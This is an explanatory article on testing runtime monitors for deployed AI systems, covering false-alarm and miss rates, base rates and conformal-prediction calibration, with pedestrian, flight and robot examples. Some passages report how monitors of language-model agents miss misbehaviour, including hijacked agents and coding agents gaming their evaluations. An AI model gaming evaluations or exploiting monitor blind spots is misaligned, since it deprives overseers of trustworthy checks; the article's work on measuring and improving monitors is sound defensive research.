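# Testing the monitors that watch deployed AI systems: coverage, likelihood and false-alarm checks

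## What a runtime monitor is made of and how its parts can be wrong

A runtime monitor consists of software, and usually people, that watch an AI system in use and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. This *watched system* may be the pedestrian-recognition software of a car, the landing software of a drone, or a language model that writes code and runs commands on a company's servers. The idea predates modern AI. Engineers have long put simple safety checkers beside the controllers of robots and railway signals, and computer-security researchers have worked on intrusion detectors since about 1980.

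Older monitors could often rely on a fixed rule. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. Nobody can write a comparable rule to detect from raw camera pixels that the software has overlooked a pedestrian, so designers use components that learn from data to recognize signs of trouble. These components produce estimates, and somebody has to measure how often they are wrong.

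### From observation to response

Suppose a language-model agent that manages a company's servers proposes a command that deletes a folder. The monitor receives the command and some of what led up to it, and a component called the *detector* turns this observation into a score. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes one simple score, "bits of rarity", which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model of normal behaviour gives to the event. A command with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, so the deletion would score 10 bits if its probability were 1/1,024.

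The next part is the threshold. If it is set at 8 bits, the deletion raises an alarm and the common command does not. Zohrevand and Glässer warn that a slightly mistuned threshold can produce a large number of false alarms or routinely let attacks through. Some monitors raise an alarm only after several flags in a row. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines this variant for language model failures such as getting stuck in repetition. It also scores timing separately from detection, because a correct alarm can still come after the failure has begun. Even alarms raised at random will sometimes come early, so a detector gets credit for early warning only where it does better than random alarms would.

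The last stage is the response, in which the monitor might block the command, page an engineer or shut the agent down. In a car, it might hand control to the driver or brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues point out that neither is always safe, because the driver may not have enough time to take over and an emergency stop on a motorway can be dangerous. They also observe that most research on monitors for machine learning covers how to raise an alert but not how to respond to it.

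The response to an alarm determines how much harm a false alarm does. *RESCUE* (2026) examines this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One detector counted the steps since the robot last made progress. On one robot model, it caught 88% of failures, but its alarms also interrupted healthy runs. The study calculated that the interruptions would do more harm than good if more than 1.01% of healthy runs raised an alarm, and the actual share was above 7%.

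### Detectors of four kinds

Some detectors use *prediction sets*. For example, a forecaster might predict a region where a pedestrian will be in one second, rather than a single point, and the monitor raises an alarm if the car's path crosses that region. *Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing the size of these sets. It uses a *calibration set*, data that the developers kept out of training, to find how large the sets must be to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. This rate, called the *coverage*, is an average and holds only as long as new cases resemble the calibration data.

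A *sequence model* learns the normal order of things such as commands in a log, positions along a path or words in a text. Given a new sequence, it returns a *likelihood*, the probability the model assigns to what actually happened, usually as a logarithm per step. The monitor flags sequences with low likelihood as suspicious. This can fail because many rare events are harmless and an attacker can imitate ordinary traffic. Zohrevand and Glässer add that the same threshold produces many more alarms where normal behaviour has a long tail of odd but legitimate events than where the tail is short.

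*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors* estimate whether an input comes from a different source than the watched system's training data. One common design is an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably out-of-distribution. Ferreira and colleagues describe a road-scene model whose list of categories contains no dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every answer the model can give is wrong, and an OOD detector might catch that. But the watched system may handle an out-of-distribution input well, and it also makes mistakes on familiar ones, so Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge detectors by whether they catch the watched system's errors.

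A monitor can also use a language model as a *reviewer*, which reads another system's output, sometimes with its reasoning, and judges whether it misbehaved. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 samples, in which each case of misbehaviour had a harmless counterpart for the same request. The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to wrongly flag more of the harmless samples (a correlation of −0.54). Extra training helped only narrowly. After training on insecure code, a small model's misses on that kind of sample fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of the misbehaviour in coding tasks where the misbehaviour consisted of gaming the evaluation.

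### Counting right and wrong alarms

Each decision of a monitor has one of four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad case | true alarm | miss |
| Harmless case | false alarm | correct silence |

This table gives three rates, each with a different denominator. The *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by all bad cases; one minus the miss rate is the detection rate, or recall. The *false-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms divided by all harmless cases. *Precision* is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms. Precision determines how often a person answering the alarms finds a bad case, but papers more often report the other two rates. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are bad, which depends on the traffic and not on the detector.

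Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

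AUROC is convenient because it requires no choice of threshold. But a monitor in use has exactly one threshold at a time, and much of the curve may lie at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. AUROC also does not account for the base rate.

### When bad cases are rare

When bad cases are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector seems accurate. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad cases and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, slightly under 1%, would be correct.

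With π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports precision this way, at a stated base rate, because the mix of cases in a test set rarely matches the mix in use. The formula also shows that any large gain in precision in the example has to come from reducing false alarms. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. To make half the alarms correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

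In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson thought operators would stop trusting a detector well before half its alarms were false, but based this on studies of power stations and paper mills because nobody had run the experiment in security.

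Recent measurements show that most alarms can be false when the problem being monitored is rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models check references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are fine. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one when attacks make up 2% of traffic.

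The same study showed that the false-alarm rate, f, also depends on how suspicious the harmless traffic looks. At the 2% attack rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when the harmless traffic was all ordinary, but 3.9% when it consisted only of hard cases, the ones easily mistaken for attacks. A false-alarm rate therefore describes a detector on a particular stream of traffic, and it can change with the traffic even if the detector stays the same.

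### Why the monitor needs a test of its own

A monitor can be broken even when the system it watches performs well. With the numbers above, a detector that is switched off and never raises an alarm would still classify 99.99% of the million cases correctly, because 99.99% are harmless. The working detector classifies about 99.0% correctly, so plain accuracy ranks it below the one that is switched off. A very reliable system makes its monitor harder to judge, because it produces few failures to test the monitor on.

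The absence of an alarm is hardly more informative. When the detector in the example raises no alarm, the probability that the case is harmless is 99.9995%, compared with 99.99% when the detector is switched off. A long period without alarms therefore looks nearly the same whether or not the monitor works. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in the high probability that a record without an alarm is harmless, which is reasonable for any single record.

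*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked the output of a language-model agent in production once a day for failures that look plausible. It raised no alarms in twelve days. Following rules fixed in advance, the study reported no precision, because with no alarms precision is zero divided by zero. People also found no failures that the monitor had missed during that time. This is mildly reassuring, but people had taken between 13 hours and 60 days to notice earlier failures of this kind, so twelve days could easily have been too short for anyone to notice a miss.

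Teams can test the monitor on cases whose true status is known, either planted failures or past traffic that people have labelled. Ferreira and colleagues note that the truth is often unavailable while a system runs, so teams have to record the data and label it afterwards. They also describe measures for the whole system, such as safety gain and residual hazard, which measure how much danger the monitor removes and how much remains.

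### Separate data, and how far to trust a measured rate

Such a test is worth little if the developers reuse their data, so they need three separate portions. The detector learns to score cases from the *training data*. It usually gives those cases lower scores than new ones, so a threshold set on them would be too low and cause extra false alarms later. The developers therefore set the threshold on a second portion, the *calibration set*, which some papers call the validation split. Because they choose the threshold to meet the target false-alarm rate on that set, they have to measure the actual rate on a third portion, the *test data*. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* uses a typical procedure. It picks the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms on the validation split within a fixed limit, then applies that threshold unchanged to the test split.

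The calibration and test sets have to be truly separate. Neighbouring frames from the same drive are nearly identical, so if one is in the calibration set and the other is in the test set, the test partly repeats the calibration data. Assigning each drive or conversation entirely to one set is safer.

Even with clean data, the threshold is a statistical estimate. Suppose a developer wants 1% false alarms, scores 1,000 harmless calibration cases, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Nine times out of ten, the true false-alarm rate on similar traffic will be between about 0.5% and 1.6%. This range reflects only the chance involved in sampling the calibration cases, and a change in traffic can add further error. The robot detector in *RESCUE* had a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms, but on fresh runs it gave 7.25% with one robot model and 7.04% with another. Detection rates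 can also miss their target. One detector of hijacked agents, whose threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks, caught 68.2% on the test data.

Test results are uncertain in the same way. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted failures, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. A perfect score needs particularly careful interpretation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, for samples of more than 30.

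By this rule, a detector that catches all of 60 planted failures may still miss up to 5% of such failures in the long run. Confirming the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,500, which was needed above to make half the alarms correct, would take about 31,500 harmless test cases without a false alarm. Those cases would also have to be independent. Frames from a single afternoon's drive are too similar to one another, so thirty thousand of them provide much less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

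### Calibration and coverage

*Calibration* has two meanings in this field. It can mean using a calibration set to choose a threshold or the size of a prediction set, as in the last few paragraphs. It can also mean *probability calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the cases that a reviewer rates as 80% likely to be bad should turn out bad. Researchers often summarize the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in one number, the expected calibration error.

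A detector can rank cases well without good probability calibration, and vice versa. If a reviewer's well-calibrated probabilities are all squared, so that 80% becomes 64%, they are now wrong. But the order of the cases is unchanged, and with a matching change of threshold the monitor raises exactly the same alarms. Conversely, a reviewer that gave every case in the earlier example a 0.01% chance of being bad would have perfect probability calibration but be useless, because it could not tell any case from any other.

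*Coverage* is the rate at which prediction sets contain the true answer. In everyday speech, it can also suggest the share of a system's activity that is monitored, which is better called *monitoring reach*. The two are independent, so prediction sets can have 95% coverage in a monitor that receives a tenth of the traffic. Reach matters because a detector can catch only the bad cases that the monitor receives. If a monitor receives 60% of the activity and its detector catches 95% of the bad cases in it, the detector catches 57% of all bad cases if these are spread evenly, and fewer if they are concentrated in the unmonitored activity.

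## Average coverage: a pedestrian-movement alarm calibrated on 100 samples

A self-driving car must forecast where a pedestrian will go to plan a path around them. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) presents an alarm for unreliable forecasts and uses conformal prediction to set its threshold.

The monitored system predicts pedestrian movement using ten small neural networks trained on recordings of people crossing a road. Each network takes the pedestrian's last 14 positions, which span a little over half a second, and predicts the next one. The ten predictions nearly coincide when the movement is familiar and spread out when it is strange. The detector's score is the variance of the predictions along the direction in which they disagree most.

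If the score exceeds the threshold, the car ignores the forecast and keeps clear of every point that a pedestrian running at 4.5 metres per second could reach. In simulations, a car that always drove this way was safe but consistently failed to reach its destination, so false alarms can hinder the car's progress. The researchers aimed for alarms on about 4% of normal time steps.

### Setting the threshold

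They used *split* conformal prediction, the most common version, in which the calibration set is separate from the training data. It has four steps.

1. Compute the detector's score for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an error rate α, and use the score at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm on any new case that scores above the threshold.

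For a prediction set, the last step is instead to include every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold. The score measures how badly a candidate fits the forecast, for example the distance between a possible position and the predicted one. For an alarm, coverage is the share of normal cases that score at or below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share that score above it.

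For the pedestrian alarm, n was 100 and α was 0.04. Since 101 × 0.96 is 96.96, the threshold was the 97th lowest score, which left three calibration scores above it.

### Why ranks are enough

Suppose the car meets a new, normally behaving pedestrian. If nothing sets this case apart from the 100 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores. The alarm stays silent if the new score is among the lowest 97, which has probability 97/101, or about 96.04%. In general the probability is k/(n + 1). Because k is rounded up, this is at least 1 − α, and if no two scores are tied, it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

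The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the forecaster or the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that it holds even if the scores are random noise. A pedestrian alarm using random scores would sound on 4% of normal steps, as guaranteed, but on only 4% of dangerous ones.

The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 101 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. A pedestrian's position largely determines their position a twenty-fourth of a second later, so successive moments of one walk are not exchangeable. Contreras and colleagues therefore took one random time step from each of 100 recorded walks.

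This makes the calibration cases exchangeable with one another, but probably not quite with a new pedestrian. The researchers took the calibration steps out of walks that they otherwise used for training, so the networks were trained on the moments just before and after each calibration step, but on no part of a new pedestrian's walk. The networks' predictions may therefore disagree less on the calibration steps than on new walks, which would make the threshold too low. The effect is probably slight because the networks are so small.

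### One calibration set out of many

The 96.04% coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets. A car in use has a single threshold from a single calibration set, so its coverage depends on which samples were drawn. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. The 96.04% is also an average over pedestrians, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher for one group of them.

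To see where the answer comes from, replace each score by the share of all normal cases that score lower. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the detector's coverage is the share belonging to the kth lowest calibration score. As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the kth lowest of n evenly spread random numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve confined to the range from 0 to 1. The result is

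coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets now mean rounding down. When scores can tie, the Beta distribution becomes a lower bound, so coverage tends to be higher.

For the pedestrian alarm, l is 4 and the distribution is Beta(97, 4). Its mean is 96.0% and its standard deviation 1.9 percentage points. Nine calibration sets in ten would give a coverage between 92.4% and 98.6%, or a false-alarm rate between 1.4% and 7.6%. The chance that the true rate is above the intended 4% is 43%, and about one calibration set in 27 would push it above 8%. (Anyone copying the formula from Contreras and colleagues should know that their theorem prints the two parameters in reverse order, which would mean an average coverage of 4%. A later appendix has them the right way round.)

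*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) illustrates the problem using a 90% coverage target. The average guarantee indicated a single predictor's coverage fairly well with 1,000 calibration cases, but with 100 cases, coverage varied too widely between predictors for the guarantee to be useful for this purpose.

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With a 90% target, that number typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. They also tabulate the sizes needed for other tolerances. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, recalculated these sizes and got slightly smaller numbers. The table gives his minimum number of calibration cases for a 90% chance that coverage is within the stated distance of its target.

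| Target coverage | Within 5 points | Within 1 point | Within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 170 | 4,326 | 17,314 |
| 90% | 90 | 2,429 | 9,733 |
| 95% | 22 | 1,270 | 5,125 |

Halving the tolerance from one point to half a point takes about four times as many cases. Contreras and colleagues calculated that, for their own target, 1,000 calibration cases would give about a 90% probability of coverage between 95% and 97%. With the 100 cases they used, the probability is 39%.

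For a monitor that must raise very few false alarms, even a tolerance of one percentage point is too loose. The error is better measured relative to the false-alarm rate itself, which gives roughly 1/√l when α is small. With l equal to 4, the standard deviation is about half the false-alarm rate. Reducing it to a tenth requires l to be about 100, which means 2,500 calibration cases at a 4% rate, and just over a million at the rate of 1 in 10,500 that made half the alarms correct in the earlier base-rate example. With fewer than 10,499 cases, the method gives no usable threshold at that lower rate, because position k lies beyond the end of the sorted list and the alarm never sounds.

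A developer who cannot collect more data can set a higher threshold. Vovk gives the formula for limiting the error rate with a chosen confidence, rather than on average. With 100 calibration cases, setting the threshold at the 99th lowest score instead of the 97th gives 91% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 4%. The average rate falls to 2%, but the alarm will also miss more dangerous cases.

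### Twelve false alarms in 270 checks

Contreras and colleagues tested the pedestrian alarm in simulated drives with ten recorded walks kept out of training and calibration. They applied the detector 27 times per walk, and 12 of the 270 checks raised an alarm, for a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, or a coverage of 95.6%.

To judge the result, one has to allow for the luck of a finite test as well as the luck of calibration. As *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes, a small test set makes measured coverage vary more than the Beta distribution suggests. The number of covered cases among m test cases follows a *beta-binomial* law. One can picture it as drawing the detector's true coverage from the Beta distribution and then tossing a coin with that probability m times. The measured coverage has

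mean = 1 − l/(n + 1)

standard deviation = √[ l(n + 1 − l)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2)) ]

Marques proves the law by counting ranks, and the proof shows why the test cases are not independent. If j of the first m test cases were covered, the next one is covered with probability (k + j)/(n + m + 1). For the pedestrian alarm, the first test case is covered with probability 97/101. If it is covered, the probability for the second rises to 98/102, because a covered case is slight evidence that the threshold came out high.

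With 100 calibration cases and 270 test cases, the standard deviation of coverage is 2.3 percentage points. The measured coverage was half a point below the mean, so the alarm passes easily. But 22 false alarms, a rate of 8.1%, would also have been within two standard deviations of the mean. The test could have detected a badly wrong threshold, but not one that produced 50% more false alarms than intended.

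Even this overstates the check's precision, because the formula assumes exchangeable test cases. The detector ran every five time steps, so successive checks shared 9 of their 14 positions. If the 270 checks carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the standard deviation would be 6.4 points and almost any plausible result would pass.

The researchers also tested detection in ten further runs, in which the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, as if to stage an accident for insurance money. The detector raised an alarm at 210 of 230 checks (91.3%). All the misses came in the first two checks after the change. The detector therefore caught every attack about half a second late, and the car avoided every collision. Conformal prediction gives no guarantee about this detection rate, because the calibration set contained only normal walks.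 In the normal runs, the car got past the pedestrian 60% of the time with the alarm and 70% when it always trusted the forecast.

The 4% target applies to a single time step, and a pedestrian is in view for many steps. The researchers also set a threshold in the same way for Trajectron++, a much larger traffic-forecasting model, and counted whole trajectories instead of steps. At least one alarm sounded in 869 of 6,230 normal trajectories, or 13.9%.

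### Limiting misses instead

Calibrating on normal cases limits false alarms, but developers who have enough bad cases can calibrate on those to limit misses. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) does this for a monitor that signals when test pilots should abort a manoeuvre. In the paper's simulation, a pilot commands the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity, and the monitor should warn the pilot a quarter of a second before that happens.

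The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. Its score is the squared distance from that prediction to the nearest stored unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger. The researchers ran simulations until they had 50 unsafe runs, scored each one against the other 49 and the safe examples, and applied the rank rule to the 50 scores. The resulting threshold should miss at most a chosen share ε of unsafe runs.

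An alarm that sounds on every flight would pass any test of this limit, since it misses nothing. (Similarly, a pedestrian alarm that never sounds has 100% coverage.) Feldman and colleagues therefore also report *classification power*, the probability that a safe run passes without an alarm, which is one minus the false-alarm rate per run. An alarm that always sounds has a classification power of zero.

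They built the monitor from ten separate datasets with 50 unsafe runs each, tested it on 500 runs, and did the same with four alternative designs. Miss rates were similar across the designs, and all stayed below the limit except one, which went slightly over. Classification power varied more. A version that replaced the prediction step with principal component analysis, a general technique for compressing data, classified poorly. The only design with more power than the full monitor used the predicted sideways acceleration directly as its score. That works here because the danger is exceeding a known limit on one number, which is rarely true of more complicated hazards.

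This last design was also the one that slightly exceeded the miss limit. The researchers attributed the excess to averaging over only ten datasets, and the Beta law supports that explanation. The design's score does not depend on the stored unsafe examples, so its calibration is ordinary split conformal prediction with 50 cases. At a limit of 10%, the expected miss rate is 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points for one dataset and 1.3 for an average of ten, so an excess of one point would not be unusual.

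The same calculation is not available for the full monitor, which uses its 50 unsafe runs both as stored examples and as calibration cases. This saves data, but *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) found no comparable finite-sample results in the literature for methods other than split conformal prediction. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) works around this by measuring how much a non-split method's coverage varies, then looking for the size of a split calibration set that would produce the same variation. With ten datasets, this approach would give only a rough estimate.

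### Reshuffling the data to test the code

A single measured coverage is too noisy to reveal most programming mistakes. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a check that repeats the calibration many times on the same data:

1. Compute the scores of all calibration and test cases once, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool, treat the first n scores as the calibration set and the rest as the test set, and compute the threshold and the measured coverage.
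3. Repeat this at least 100 times with new shuffles.
4. Compare the histogram of the measured coverages with the beta-binomial law.

The average coverage over R shuffles should be 1 − l/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is that of a single split divided by √R. MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, includes a worked example of a coverage check, *Coverage validity for regression tasks*, to verify its own methods.

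Suppose a developer with 100 calibration cases, 150 test cases and a 96% target forgets the "+ 1" in the formula for k, and so takes the 96th lowest score instead of the 97th. Average coverage drops from 96.0% to 95.0%. Nobody would notice a drop that small in a single split, where the standard deviation is 2.5 points. Averaging over 100 shuffles cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 points, about a quarter of the drop, so the error becomes noticeable.

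A misplaced bracket does more damage. Many software libraries take the threshold's position as a fraction, which should be ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n, or 0.97 here. If the developer writes ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)/n⌉ instead, the program rounds 0.9696 up to 1 and returns the highest calibration score, which raises coverage to 99.0%. The detector is then much less sensitive than its developer intended, although the change looks like an improvement on a report of false alarms.

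The check cannot detect some problems with the data. In Marques's proof, the beta-binomial law requires only exchangeable cases without ties, and a random shuffle makes any pool exchangeable. Correct code will therefore pass even if half the pool came from the training data, or if the calibration cases came from one city and the test cases from another, because shuffling spreads such differences evenly over both sides of the split.

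Contreras and colleagues ran a similar check with 3,000 trials, separate from the test on 270 real checks. They had too few recordings for this, so they trained another network to generate artificial walks. Each trial used 100 new walks to set a threshold and 150 others to measure coverage. The histogram closely matched the Beta distribution, which is good evidence that the threshold calculation works. (With one test point per walk, the histogram should be wider than the Beta curve, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of 1.9.) But both sets of walks came from the same generator, and the forecasting networks had trained on neither, so the trials could not reveal a difference between artificial and real pedestrians, or any effect of taking the real calibration steps from training walks.

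To find faults in the data, developers have to leave it unshuffled. They calibrate on the actual calibration set, test on separate cases from the monitor's intended setting, and compare the single coverage result with the beta-binomial law. If the code has passed the shuffling check but coverage is still far too low, the most likely causes are *leakage* and *shift*. Leakage means that training cases, or near-copies of them, got into the calibration set. Shift means that the traffic has changed since the developers collected the calibration data.

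Fresh cases from the original source can help distinguish leakage from a shift in traffic. If the fresh cases score higher than the calibration cases, leakage is the likely cause, since the two sets differ only in the model's previous exposure to them. If they score about the same and only the new traffic scores higher, the traffic has shifted. Dependence between test cases can also produce a surprising result, because ten long walks can easily include two unusual pedestrians who set off most of the alarms.

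If a threshold performs badly on test data, Contreras and colleagues suggest either adding independent new cases to the calibration set or reshuffling the training and calibration data and trying again. Adding cases is sound, but reshuffling until the test result looks right turns the test data into calibration data, so the developers would need a new test set.

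## Coverage in subgroups, over whole runs and under changing conditions

Prediction sets can have the right coverage on average and still fail badly for a small group. Suppose engineers test a car's prediction sets on 950 adult pedestrians and 50 children. The sets contain the true position of 874 adults (92%) but only 26 children (52%). Overall coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the 90% the engineers intended.

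Coverage can be even lower in smaller groups. If coverage is 100% for everyone else, a group that makes up a share w of the traffic can have coverage as low as 1 − α/w. With a 90% target, a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic could have 0% coverage, and the average would still be 90%.

Developers who know the group in advance can calibrate on it separately by applying the rank rule of split conformal prediction to the children's scores alone. This gives a separate 90% guarantee for children, but it is based on less data. With 50 children in the calibration set, their coverage would vary from one calibration set to the next with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Separate calibration also does not help groups that nobody thought of, such as people pushing bicycles.

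### Why no method can guarantee even coverage

*Conditional coverage* means that the sets contain the true answer at the target rate for every input, and not only on average:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) = 1 − α for almost every x

Here X is the input, Y the true answer and C(X) the prediction set. Vovk proved in 2012 that no method can guarantee this with useful sets unless it makes assumptions about the data. Inputs such as positions and speeds vary continuously, so the calibration set practically never contains the same input twice. Pedestrians at one exact position and speed could therefore behave quite differently from those at neighbouring ones without the calibration data showing it. A guarantee that has to hold even in that case cannot rely on the neighbouring inputs, which are the only evidence available.

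If the answer could be any real number, the sets would have to be infinitely large at least 1 − α of the time. For α = 0.1, a trivial method does this by ignoring the input and returning the set of all real numbers 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. It has 90% coverage at every input but gives the car no information.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a particular monitor may still have nearly even coverage on its actual traffic, and developers can only find out whether it does by testing.

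### Groups, slabs and set sizes

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual measures of uneven coverage and proposes a new one. The most common measure is the *coverage gap*. Developers divide the test cases into groups, measure the coverage in each, and average the absolute differences from the target. In the example, coverage differs from the target by 2 points for adults and 38 for children, so the gap is 20 points if the groups count equally and 3.8 points if they are weighted by size.

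This measure needs many cases in every group. In a group of 50 with a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage will be off by 3.3 points on average, just by chance. Sets with the same true coverage in every group would then have a measured gap almost as large as the weighted gap in the example. The choice of groups matters just as much. If the engineers grouped the pedestrians by city and every city had the same share of children, the gap would be zero. When there are no obvious groups, developers often use a clustering algorithm to form them, but it may divide the cases by features unrelated to coverage.

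*Worst-slab coverage* needs no predefined groups. It is the lowest coverage found in a search over many slabs, each containing at least a minimum share of the test cases. A slab is the region between two parallel boundaries in the space of inputs, such as all pedestrians for whom a weighted sum of speed and distance lies between two values. The lowest of many noisy estimates is nearly always too low, even when true coverage is the same in every slab. More input variables give more directions to search, which makes this bias worse.

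*Size-stratified coverage* groups cases by the size of their prediction sets. It can reveal that a forecaster gives overly small sets to hard cases, and it works however complicated the inputs are. But many forecasters draw a region of the same size around every prediction, which puts all cases in one group and leaves no groups to compare.

### Testing whether errors are predictable

The new measure is the *excess risk of the target coverage* (ERT). It rests on the idea that if coverage is the same everywhere, nobody can predict from the input which sets will leave out the true answer. The procedure is:

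1. For each test case, record Z = 1 if the set contains the true answer and Z = 0 if it does not.
2. Split the test cases into five parts. Train a classifier on four of them to predict Z from the input, and apply it to the fifth. Repeat this until every part has been the held-out one.
3. Compare the classifier's predictions h(X) with the constant prediction 1 − α, using a loss such as the squared error, for which the true probability is the best prediction.

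The result is the average, over all held-out cases, of

(1 − α − Z)² − (h(X) − Z)²

If this is clearly above zero, the classifier has beaten the constant, and coverage is not 1 − α everywhere.

The result is a lower bound on the true unevenness. To see why, take inputs where the true coverage is p. The average squared error of any prediction q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected difference between the two losses is

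(p − (1 − α))² − (p − h)²

The first term is the squared deviation from the target, the quantity the developer wants to know. The second is the classifier's error, which can only reduce the result. A poor classifier may therefore miss unevenness, but it won't indicate unevenness that isn't there, except by chance. In the pedestrian example, the result with a perfect classifier would be 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.38², or 0.0076.

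Braun and colleagues recommend a version based on absolute deviations, which is easier to estimate and interpret. The classifier only predicts whether coverage at an input is above or below the target. It scores Z − (1 − α) for "above" and (1 − α) − Z for "below", while the constant prediction scores zero. A classifier that labels adults "above" and children "below" scores an average of 0.02 per adult and 0.38 per child, or 0.038 overall. This equals the weighted coverage gap, but here the classifier identifies the groups without being given them.

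At a 90% target, the gain on a single case has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the average over 1,500 cases has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. An estimate below about 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. Coverage that is the same everywhere but off target also affects the result. If calibration happened to produce a threshold with 93% coverage everywhere, the absolute version of the test would give an estimate of 3 points. Developers should therefore check the average coverage first.

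The squared and absolute results can both be split into a part for coverage above the target and a part for coverage below it. The part below the target matters more in a safety monitor, because coverage above the target only makes the sets larger and increases false alarms.

### How well the test works

Braun and colleagues compared the measures on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each case had eight inputs, but only the first affected the spread of the outcomes. Standard conformal prediction gave every case an interval of the same width, so coverage ranged from nearly 100% where the first input was close to zero to about 66% at its extremes. For comparison, they constructed ideal intervals with exactly 90% coverage everywhere. The table gives the results on 1,500 test cases.

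| Measure | Uneven coverage | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| True average deviation | 0.098 | 0 |
| Excess risk, absolute version | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Coverage gap | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Size-stratified coverage error | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Only the excess-risk test distinguished the two cases. The coverage gap was small in both because the clustering algorithm, with eight inputs to work from, did not separate the test cases by the one input that mattered. Worst-slab coverage suggested a serious problem in both, and still did for the ideal intervals with 50,000 test cases.

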